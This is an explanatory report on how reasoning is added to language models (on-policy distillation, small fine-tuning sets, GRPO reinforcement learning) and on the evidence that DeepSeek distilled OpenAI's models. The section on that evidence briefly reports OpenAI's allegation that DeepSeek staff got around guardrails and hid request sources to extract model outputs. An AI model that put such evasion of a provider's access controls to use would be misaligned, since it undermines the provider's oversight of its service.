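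This happens because, under reverse KL, the update to a token's raw score is proportional to the probability the student already gives that token. If the student gives the right digit one chance in a thousand, it almost never writes that digit, so the teacher almost never rewards it. Penalties for wrong digits teach the right one only very indirectly. Under forward KL, the update is proportional to the teacher's probability minus the student's, which is close to its maximum when the teacher is certain of the right digit and the student gives it almost no probability.

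Tang and Yang confirmed this by changing only the direction of the divergence. With forward KL on the student's own rollouts, Qwen3-4B answered 54.10% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 10.95% under reverse KL, and Gemma-2-2B answered 94.10%, compared with 32.95%. Forward KL taught facts equally well on text the teacher had written, so it made no difference who wrote the text. Skill did depend on who wrote it. Both models gave higher probability to correct solutions of unfamiliar trees after practising on their own rollouts than after training on the teacher's text, though their accuracy was higher in only three of four comparisons. Reverse KL was not essential for skill, since in Qwen3-4B forward KL on the student's rollouts taught trees about as well, at 76.4% against 76.8%. A mixed objective did better than either on both facts and trees.

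A random table is an extreme case of a fact, so the researchers also tested real facts. They fine-tuned a teacher on 809 questions about events of 2026 until it answered 84.55% correctly. After distillation, the student's accuracy fell from 11.25% to 9.64%. With a mathematics teacher, the student's score on 201 competition problems rose from 17.41% to 23.88%, a gain of 13 problems that closed only about a quarter of the gap to the teacher's 43.78%. These results therefore support the claim about facts more strongly than the claim about skill.

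Other studies disagree about whether distillation teaches new skills. The Qwen team measured pass@64, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 64 attempts. On-policy distillation raised it from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025, while reinforcement learning left it unchanged. Each AIME has 30 problems, so each gain is one problem. Tang and Yang cite studies in which the original model caught up with the distilled one when both were given many attempts, which would mean that distillation mainly made existing abilities more reliable. Their own trees are the clearest evidence for a new skill, because the students could solve hardly any of them beforehand.

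The base model is therefore very important for someone trying to catch up. On-policy distillation with reverse KL can teach a model to reason better with its knowledge, but the knowledge has to come from pretraining or from fine-tuning on text. Thinking Machines Lab gives a similar reason for fine-tuning first. Fine-tuning makes the relevant tokens likely enough for the student to generate, and the student can then learn which of them to choose during the on-policy stage.

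### When the teacher's scores do not help

The method can also fail with a teacher that performs well. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tried two teachers for the 1.5B student that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. When the teacher was a copy of the same 1.5B model after further reinforcement learning, the student closed more than 80% of the gap to it. The second teacher, DeepSeek's 7B student, was slightly better at mathematics but produced no improvement.

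Li and colleagues think the 7B model had little to teach the original 1.5B model because DeepSeek had trained both on the same data. They tested this by making the improved 1.5B model the student. With its own earlier version as the teacher, it lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. With the 7B model as the teacher, it fell to almost the same level, even though the 7B model had a higher score than the student. A teacher therefore needs abilities that the student's training did not already include, which a higher score doesn't guarantee.

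The teacher's reasoning must also be similar enough to the student's for the student to learn from it. The two models' lists of most likely next tokens grew steadily more alike in the successful run but not in the failed one. When the models start too far apart, ordinary fine-tuning can bring them closer. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.7B student on 200,000 of a teacher's answers before the on-policy stage, and it ended up performing much better than a student that skipped this step.

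Long rollouts also cause a problem, because the teacher's next-token predictions become less useful the further the student has gone in its own direction. When Li and colleagues had a teacher take over the student's solutions after 1,000 tokens, accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than when the student continued. After 16,000 tokens, the gain was only 2 points. Training worked best with rollouts of up to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens and became unstable at 10,000 and 15,000. This is a serious limitation for agents, whose tasks can run much longer, although the experiments used a very small model.

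### Why a closed model cannot normally be the teacher

Closed providers mostly withhold token probabilities, so the teacher normally has to be an open-weight model or one the developer owns. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) notes that the teacher and student must also share a tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, which restricts the choice even among open-weight teachers. *Towards Cross-Tokenizer Distillation* (2024) explains that the KL divergence is undefined when two models choose from different lists of tokens. The paper proposes another loss that avoids this problem but still needs the teacher's probabilities.

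Researchers have developed substitutes that use only text. *SODA* (2026) describes one called generative adversarial distillation. A second model learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and the student trains to get a higher score from it. Because the feedback concerns the student's own attempts, a closed model can support a form of on-policy training. But the second model imitates the teacher's judgement and scores each answer as a whole, without the token-by-token detail that makes the standard method efficient.

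### Many teachers for one student

Laboratories that own their teachers now use the method to combine specialist models into one. Reinforcement learning on mathematics can make a model worse at writing, and training on everything at once produces conflicts. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the alternative that the Chinese company Xiaomi used for its MiMo-V2-Flash model. Developers first fine-tune a base model on general data. They then make several copies and train each one with reinforcement learning in a single field. Finally, the fine-tuned model becomes the student and practises on questions from all the fields, and the matching specialist scores each attempt.

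Ma and colleagues compared multi-teacher distillation with other ways of combining three specialists, in mathematics, software engineering and following instructions. On a scale where 0 is the student's starting level and 1 is the specialist's level in each field, multi-teacher distillation reached 0.94, reinforcement learning on all three fields together 0.88, and fine-tuning on the specialists' answers 0.82. Distillation also needed far fewer student rollouts than joint reinforcement learning, for example about 25,000 instead of at least 150,000 for following instructions. But each specialist had already used 150,000 or more in its own training, so the method doesn't reduce the total. It does produce a better combined model and let separate teams work in parallel.

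These numbers may overstate the advantage of on-policy distillation over fine-tuning. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can match its accuracy when developers tune the settings carefully and filter the answers. Laboratories have still widely adopted on-policy distillation. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models trained with it.

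Ma and colleagues also tried a stronger outside teacher, replacing the mathematics specialist with the much larger Qwen3-235B. The student scored 51.6% on the 2026 AIME, below both the 65.3% it reached with the specialist and the 54.5% it scored before distillation. In a second version that compared the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position, training collapsed and the score fell below 1%. The outside teacher's probabilities differed from the student's about five times as much as the specialist's did. This fits Li and colleagues' finding about compatible reasoning and suggests that even open access to a powerful model's probabilities may be of little use without careful preparation.

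### How DeepSeek trained V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's own report on its model, describes more than ten teachers. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning models for particular fields and then applying reinforcement learning. It used them to train one student on the student's own rollouts, with this loss:

L = Σ_i w_i · KL(q ‖ p_i)

Here p_i stands for teacher *i*'s probabilities, and w_i for the weight DeepSeek gives that teacher. This stage replaced the mixed reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for V3.2.

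DeepSeek compares the probabilities that teacher and student assign to every token in a vocabulary of about 128,000, because it found that scoring only the token the student wrote made training unstable. Li and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both found that scoring only that token worked about as well, but with much smaller models and closely related teachers. Storing a probability for every token would take an enormous amount of memory, so DeepSeek saves each teacher's last internal state and recalculates the probabilities when it needs them. It keeps all the teachers' weights in its own storage and loads them as needed.

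GPT or Claude would not fit this design as a scoring teacher, because DeepSeek would have needed the model's weights. DeepSeek could technically have used an American open-weight model, but the report describes the teachers as specialists from DeepSeek's own training pipeline. Text from closed American models could still have been used earlier. Every specialist was first fine-tuned on example answers, and DeepSeek does not identify who or what wrote them in its description of that phase.

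## How much reasoning can a small training budget add?

In early 2025, two research groups each added basic reasoning to the same open-weight 32B model by fine-tuning it on about a thousand examples. This takes far fewer resources than merging more than ten specialist teachers into one model, as DeepSeek did for V4, which requires a large laboratory.

### A thousand worked solutions

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) began with 59,029 questions, about half of them from one large collection of mathematics problems. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, whose reasoning customers could read at the time, to generate a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted examples and any question that either of two Qwen models could solve. From the rest they chose 1,000 questions across 50 subjects, favouring those with long traces. They did not require the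 answers to be correct, and only 53.6% of those in the final set were. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs, or about 7 GPU hours, which would cost about $14 at $2 per GPU hour.

The team also found a simple way to make the finished model reason for longer. When the model was about to end its reasoning, the software blocked the end marker and added the word "Wait". The model then often rechecked its work and corrected a mistake.

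In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) used 817 problems selected from tens of millions. They took solutions from official answer keys, human experts and several models, including DeepSeek-R1, and kept the ones that explained and checked each step most carefully. The table gives the results as percentages. The starting model appears twice because the two groups tested it under different conditions.

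| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, s1 team's test | none | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with "Wait" added | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Starting model, LIMO team's test | none | 16.5 | 79.4 | 48.0 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek's 32B student of R1 | about 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
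| OpenAI o1-preview | not public | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |

On AIME 2024, s1 raised its score from 8 problems to 15, and adding "Wait" raised it to 17. Both models beat o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, at mathematics. This was startling in early 2025 but no longer is, since Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports a score of 97.0% on AIME 2025.

A small training budget also adds more reasoning ability than it used to. In Yang and colleagues' comparison of teachers, Qwen3-14B and Qwen2.5-7B were trained on the same R1 solutions. Qwen3-14B scored about 30 points higher than Qwen2.5-7B, which is older and half the size, so the difference must come from the models themselves.

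Ye and colleagues had tested this more cleanly by fine-tuning Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples. This model has the same size and architecture as their usual starting model, Qwen2.5, but its pretraining data had much less high-quality mathematics and code. After fine-tuning, it scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.4% on MATH-500. They argue that Qwen2.5 already had the mathematical knowledge, and that the examples mainly showed it how to use that knowledge in extended reasoning.

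Another possible explanation is that Qwen2.5 had already seen some of the test problems. This is a real concern with Qwen models, but it probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. LIMO also raised the score on problems from the 2024 Chinese High School Mathematics League from 27.3% to 75.4%, although its training examples contained no Chinese problems.

The $14 for s1 pays only for the last step. It excludes generating Gemini's 59,000 solutions, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade attempts and sort questions by subject, and the versions that didn't work. Muennighoff and colleagues needed the larger pool because choosing 1,000 solutions at random, or only for length or variety, made AIME performance around 30% worse on average. LIMO used R1 and R1's 32B student to screen problems as well as to solve them. Neither budget includes what Google or DeepSeek spent on the teacher models. The follow-up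 model, s1.1, still needed a teacher, and according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), it replaced Gemini's traces with R1's.

These experiments show that once one model reasons well, it is cheap to train another to do the same. The cost of developing that ability in the first place depends on reinforcement learning.

### Learning from right and wrong answers

In RLVR, the model needs questions with checkable answers but no worked solutions. The usual algorithm, and the one DeepSeek used for R1, is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same question, and a program gives each attempt a reward *r*, here 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each attempt then gets an advantage:

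A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from only the attempts at that question. Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantages of the two correct attempts add up to the same magnitude as those of the six wrong ones. A correct attempt gets more weight when correct attempts are rarer. If only one of the eight had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65.

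This feedback is less detailed than the feedback in on-policy distillation, where a teacher scores every token. A correct solution of 5,000 tokens gets a single score, which rewards its wasted steps as well as its useful ones. Over many attempts, useful steps appear more often in correct solutions than in incorrect ones, so the model gradually learns to favor them.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the question, however much computing power the attempts used. A model that solves a question 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts 92% of the time. With sixteen attempts, it will still fail all of them 85% of the time.

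Microsoft AI's training software therefore discards such questions. With its typical settings, the model first makes 16 attempts, and the software drops the question unless between 5% and 80% of them succeed. The model then makes 112 more attempts, and the software keeps the question only if between 10% and 80% of all 128 succeed. This saves a great deal of computing power, but the model doesn't train on the questions it finds hardest until it has improved on others.

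A few teacher traces can get a weak model past this obstacle. If fine-tuning on them raises the success rate on a type of question from 0.1% to 10%, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises from under 1% to 57%, which gives reinforcement learning successes to reinforce. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reports this effect in three small language models on artificial tasks that required combining several simple operations. Some of the models could perform every operation reliably but never produced a complete solution, and reinforcement learning did not help them. After a modest amount of fine-tuning on complete solutions, reinforcement learning helped substantially.

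### What R1-Zero learned, and what it cost

A strong enough base model doesn't need those traces. DeepSeek applied GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base with no fine-tuning beforehand. It used a short template to prompt the model to write its reasoning before its answer, and based the rewards only on the answer and the format. The run took about 5.3 million attempts, roughly as many as DeepSeek used to train the 32B Qwen model without a teacher.

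The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, or 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers. Its solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, although nobody had shown the model examples of checking its work. Its solutions also mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read. For the released R1, DeepSeek therefore started over, training first on a few thousand readable examples and then doing further rounds of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning.

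DeepSeek published R1's training cost in the version of *DeepSeek-R1* that appeared in *Nature* in 2025. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* describes this as the company's first estimate for R1. The well-known $294,000 figure covers only the last three rows of the table below. The first row comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). All the figures assume that renting an H800 GPU costs $2 per hour.

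| Stage | GPU hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, almost all of it pretraining | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

Adding reasoning cost about 5% as much as training the base model. The R1 figure is the relevant one for a follower who can download a comparable base model, but it is far below what DeepSeek spent in total. The V3 figure excludes earlier research and test runs, and the R1 figure excludes experiments on a smaller model of about 30 billion weights, which DeepSeek ran on other GPUs and gave no cost for. Neither includes salaries. Both would also leave out the value of any text distilled from OpenAI's models, which OpenAI alleges DeepSeek used.

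Other groups soon repeated the method on a much smaller scale. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected several of these replications in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. CodeR1-Zero trained a 7B Qwen model on 12,000 programming problems for 832 steps, and Oat-Zero raised a 7B mathematics model's single-attempt accuracy by nearly 30 points. In their own run, Yue and colleagues used just 2,000 mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem at each step, and accuracy on those problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%. None of these runs came close to R1-Zero, but they showed that the method worked without a laboratory's resources.

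### Microsoft's model without a teacher

Sceptics could still wonder whether a competitive model needs another company's model somewhere in its history. Web pretraining data now contains a lot of AI-written text, and a base model may have learned to reason at length from it. To avoid this, Microsoft AI pretrained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens of human-written text, used no synthetic data at that stage, and tried to remove AI-generated pages from its sources. It then started reinforcement learning from a checkpoint that had never trained on reasoning traces.

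The developers trained three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for programming with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. They merged these by fine-tuning a single model on the specialists' solutions, then finished with a short round of reinforcement learning. Training occasionally collapsed in the early runs. When it did, the team fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on about a million solutions from the failed run and continued training from there. This is also distillation, but from earlier versions of the same model.

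The model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, 94.5% on AIME 2026, and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test. Microsoft AI describes it as competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on many benchmarks. A model can therefore learn to reason well without a teacher model.

"Without distillation" means that the model did not learn to imitate a third party's model, but it doesn't rule out every influence from other models. Language models helped extract Microsoft's questions and answers from textbooks and rewrite some of the questions, and an AI judge marked some of the attempts. Microsoft AI says it started from scratch partly because abilities acquired by distillation are less robust and harder to steer. The success of one undistilled model doesn't establish that design principle.

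Microsoft's training budget was also large. The model has about a trillion weights and uses 35 billion of them for each token. At the usual six operations per active weight per token, pretraining and the stage after it took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. The reinforcement learning for science and mathematics used more than five million problems and ran for thousands of steps. Microsoft's experience suggests that a developer can replace the teacher, but only with a great deal of computing power and engineering.

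### Does the training add ability or bring it out?

Yue and colleagues argue that current reinforcement learning makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally, and that R1-Zero's jump on AIME comes mostly from this rather than from a new ability. Their evidence is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves within *k* attempts.

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 80% of attempts and never solves B. Its average accuracy on one attempt rises from 6% to 40%. But with 128 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model solves only A, so pass@128 falls from 96% to 50%.

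Yue and colleagues compared base Qwen and Llama models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, to their trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science questions, the 32B base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

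A model could guess some answers correctly with enough attempts, so the researchers read solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On AIME, the base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for five of the six problems they could judge. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because a solution has to pass a whole set of tests. This part of the argument seems sound to me because the independent checks of reasoning, which are rare in this literature, agree with the scores.

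By contrast, DeepSeek's 7B model distilled from R1 far outperformed its base model however many attempts each was given, so it could solve problems that the base model apparently could not. If that holds generally, a follower who relies only on a small amount of reinforcement learning is limited to problems the base model can already solve occasionally, and distilling from a teacher offers a way past that limit. But Yue and colleagues studied only modest reinforcement learning runs, and left open whether much longer training would eventually overtake the base model.

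A stranger result also suggests that the training mostly brings out existing abilities. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the model must have had most of this ability already. The same rewards often produced no gain in Llama and OLMo models.

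Shao and colleagues blame clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 10% can rise only to 12%. For a token at 90%, the cap would be 108%, so clipping never restricts its rise. As a result, random pushes up and down no longer cancel out, and behaviors that are already common become more common. This model often reasoned by writing computer code without running it, and the share of solutions that did so rose from 65% to over 90%.

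Researchers still disagree about why random rewards can raise scores. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward programs, describes two rival explanations. The first is that the model had memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model. The second is that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that strong models of any family can benefit. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) likewise offers a model of why random rewards can help even without a contaminated test. Whichever explanation is right, a large gain on an old benchmark with a Qwen model is weak evidence that a cheap training method works, and much of the early work on small budgets,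 including s1 and LIMO, used Qwen models.

Several studies from 2026 argue that reinforcement learning can do more than bring out existing abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) starts from the fact that the chance of completing a long solution is the product of the chances of getting each step right. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time completes the solution about once in a thousand attempts. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 80%, the model succeeds about once in nine attempts. It can then solve a problem that was practically out of reach, without having learned any new individual steps.

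*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training. Some problems that the model could not solve in 256 attempts became solvable, while others stopped being solvable, and these losses increasingly offset the gains in the total. Training on only the hardest group of questions raised pass@256 above the base model's. The falling total that Yue and colleagues measured therefore doesn't rule out that the model learned something new.

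The disagreement was still going on in November 2026. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changes which answers a model gives but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) attributes the conflicting results to primacy bias, a model's tendency to be shaped too strongly by what it learns early in training. Qu argues that the answer depends on the base model. If the model already produces complete solutions occasionally, reinforcement learning makes them common. If it has the separate skills but never combines them, it may learn to, provided that some attempts succeed. If it lacks the skills, it needs other training first.

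Qu's account fits most of the evidence, and the two camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for going beyond the base model, but agrees that ordinary RLVR gets no signal from problems the model never solves, and proposes a curriculum to get around this. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) lists other ways to extend what a model can solve, including distillation, search and tools.

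Before training, a developer with little money can have the base model attempt a sample of the target problems a few hundred times. If it sometimes succeeds, reinforcement learning alone may be enough. If it never does, the money is probably better spent on buying or generating a few hundred good solutions than on more attempts.

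## Did DeepSeek train R1 on OpenAI's models?

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and within days OpenAI accused it of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. People often conflate four claims about this. The first is that DeepSeek's training data contained text from OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek has more or less admitted. The second is that DeepSeek collected this text on purpose, which is likely, though the public evidence is mostly statements by OpenAI and the US government. The third is that DeepSeek broke OpenAI's terms of use, which is almost certainly true if it collected the text deliberately. The fourth is that the text explains R1's reasoning ability, which has little support and good evidence against it.

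### The first accusations

According to the Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek*, the company's app rose to the top of the iPhone App Store charts and technology shares fell on 27 January, because R1's low reported training cost made other AI companies look overvalued. The cost was usually given as about $6 million, but that was DeepSeek's figure for V3, the model R1 was built on. The figure later published for R1's own training was far smaller.

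OpenAI and its partner Microsoft opened an inquiry into whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without authorisation, according to a Bloomberg article carried by the Taipei Times (2026). Bloomberg had reported in January 2025 that, in autumn 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed to be linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. This is the most relevant of the early evidence because it concerns the months before R1 came out. But it is a press account of what two business partners believed about a competitor, and heavy use of an API does not show what the customer did with the text.

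David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but he did not describe that evidence. He may have seen evidence that the public has not, but his claim is only an assertion while that evidence is undisclosed.

Many people found OpenAI's complaint hypocritical. Gizmodo pointed out that OpenAI had taken content from across the web without permission, and CyberScoop notes that American labs face lawsuits over their own training data. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI, but it doesn't help establish whether DeepSeek trained R1 on OpenAI's models.

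After V3's release in December 2024, users also noticed that it sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT. This is good evidence that its training data contained ChatGPT's text, but it reveals little about how the text got there. By 2024 the web was full of ChatGPT conversations, including the public collections that Gudibande and colleagues had used for their imitation experiments. A model trained to predict web text will learn that "I am a language model called" is often followed by "ChatGPT", and will keep completing the phrase that way unless later training teaches it another name. Someone who had bought ChatGPT's answers in bulk could also have deleted every answer containing "ChatGPT" or "OpenAI" in a few minutes, so deliberate copying need not have left this trace.

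### The House report and DeepSeek's reply

In April 2025, the US House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates competition with China, published *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025). The report's executive summary calls it "highly likely" that DeepSeek used unlawful distillation to create its model. The committee's press release announcing the report, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), drops that qualification and presents the unlawful use of American material as established.

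*DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (Claims Journal, 2025) reports that the House committee's finding on distillation drew on testimony from OpenAI. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its guardrails to extract reasoning outputs, and had used its models to filter and transform training data and to grade answers. Grading is easy to overlook as a form of help because it leaves none of the teacher's wording in the student's data. The testimony is more specific than anything said in January, but the committee's finding adds little independent support for it.

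DeepSeek's fullest reply came in September 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper with the referees' questions and the researchers' answers. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the base model had trained on web text that included AI-written text. According to the paper, some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include synthetic data from OpenAI's models in the final phase of pretraining.

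This is the only admission in the case. DeepSeek admits to having OpenAI's text in its data but denies having sought it out. The denial covers only reasoning examples and one phase of pretraining. It does not rule out the grading and filtering that OpenAI described, or the use of ordinary answers about writing and general knowledge. Referees can press researchers on such points, but peer review does not normally include an audit of trillions of tokens of training data.

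Some critics see a further admission in the R1 paper. Yusuf Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told the House committee in 2026 that DeepSeek had described using external data to improve R1. DeepSeek did use a few thousand worked examples to make R1's reasoning readable. The first version of the paper, from January 2025, lists several ways of making them, including rewriting R1-Zero's outputs and prompting "models" for detailed answers. It doesn't name those models, which is a real gap in the account but not an admission that they were OpenAI's.

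### OpenAI's letter of February 2026

OpenAI wrote to the same committee on 12 February 2026. Seetharaman and Arámburo of Reuters quote it as having "observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways around its access restrictions and reaching its models through third-party routers that hide where requests come from. OpenAI also said it knew that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models automatically for distillation. Bloomberg's article also mentions networks of unauthorised resellers. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

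If OpenAI is right about who controlled the accounts, this is strong evidence of intent, because hiding the source of requests and automating the collection of outputs takes deliberate effort. OpenAI is well placed to know because it holds the records of its own service, but outsiders cannot check how it linked the accounts to DeepSeek's staff. OpenAI also has a commercial motive to accuse DeepSeek. Bloomberg notes that DeepSeek's models have no monthly subscription, which threatens companies that charge for theirs.

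The letter is weaker evidence about R1 itself. It describes "ongoing efforts" and new methods of evasion, and Bloomberg understood the purpose to be training R1's successor. If DeepSeek was distilling OpenAI's models in 2025, it is more likely to have done so in 2024, but by 2025 R1's success had given it more money, more staff and much more to lose by falling behind. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, presents the letter as new evidence of distillation, though it would be more accurate to call it a more detailed allegation.

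### What the US agencies say about DeepSeek

The US government then adopted the accusation as its position. In April 2026 the State Department sent a cable that mentions DeepSeek, instructing its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026). On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI stated in a joint advisory (2026) that DeepSeek has run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to produce synthetic training data for its models, including R1.

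This advisory carries more weight than OpenAI's letter because the agencies may have their own intelligence and do not sell a competing product. However, they publish their conclusions without the supporting logs or documents, so readers cannot tell how much of the information came from the companies. The agencies also write in support of a policy. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the advisory cites two White House memoranda and appears to be part of a broader push by the administration.

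The dates given for DeepSeek are also a problem. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train "their R1 and V3 models". But the original V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before nine of the twelve American models existed.

| Model on the agencies' list | Released | Earliest DeepSeek version it could have helped to train |
|---|---|---|
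| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3 and R1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3 and R1 |
| "GPT-4 Mini" (if this means GPT-4o mini) | July 2024 | V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324 (March 2025) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March–April 2025 | R1-0528 (May 2025) |
| "GPT-4 Nano" (probably GPT-4.1 nano) | April 2025 | R1-0528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1 |
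| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1 at the very end, more plausibly V3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |

The agencies probably use "R1 and V3" for whole families of models. DeepSeek kept both names through several updates, and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that US government researchers tested R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 as three separate models. If so, most of the list makes sense, but GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the agencies' own mid-2025 limit. FDD mentions a claim that fits the timeline better, that the updated R1 of mid-2025 had learned from Google's Gemini. For the R1 that alarmed investors in January, the list leaves only GPT-4 and its relatives as possible sources, since it does not include OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

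The agencies also list what DeepSeek extracted, including legal work, rule-driven API tasks, question answering, coaching and assistant behaviour, agentic functions, and creative and occupational writing. Some entries are vague, such as "functional creation optimization", which might refer to code. Mathematics is not on the list, although the agencies name it in their account of another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. R1 became famous for mathematics and programming, but the listed skills look much more like the 200,000 general examples in R1's fine-tuning data than the 600,000 reasoning examples.

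### The argument over $5.6 million

The agencies call DeepSeek's published cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out "the true cost of the data" acquired through distillation. The figure covers only GPU rental for V3's training, so it does exclude any data costs, but many journalists reported it as the full cost of building a frontier model. SecureWorld notes that the agencies offer no cost accounting of their own.

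Buying the text would have cost little. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens written by GPT-4o. At that price, 4.3 billion tokens, as many as DeepSeek later used to train its six small student models, would have cost about $43,000, less than 1% of $5.6 million. The criticism makes more sense if "true cost" means what OpenAI spent to build the model that wrote the text, but no developer includes the cost of building other people's tools in its training budget.

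Training on ChatGPT's output doesn't directly contradict DeepSeek's claims of low cost and modest hardware, though FDD also argues that it does. Distilled text can make a model better for the same number of GPU hours, but it doesn't change how many hours DeepSeek used. It does affect whether a company without access to such text could have got the same model for the same money, which is what investors wanted to know in January 2025.

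China's government rejects these accusations. In April 2026, its embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. After the September advisory, an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies named in the advisory responded to requests for comment. The embassy's denials are general and don't address the accounts, routers or code that OpenAI described, but a company can hardly rebut logs that its accusers have not published.

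### Was the collection deliberate, and did it break the terms?

There is fairly strong evidence that DeepSeek deliberately collected outputs from American models after R1's release. OpenAI describes disguised access and automated collection, the US agencies agree, and Anthropic has separately accused DeepSeek, citing its own records. Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, found "strong evidence" that Chinese AI companies distil American models. Toner directs a research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.

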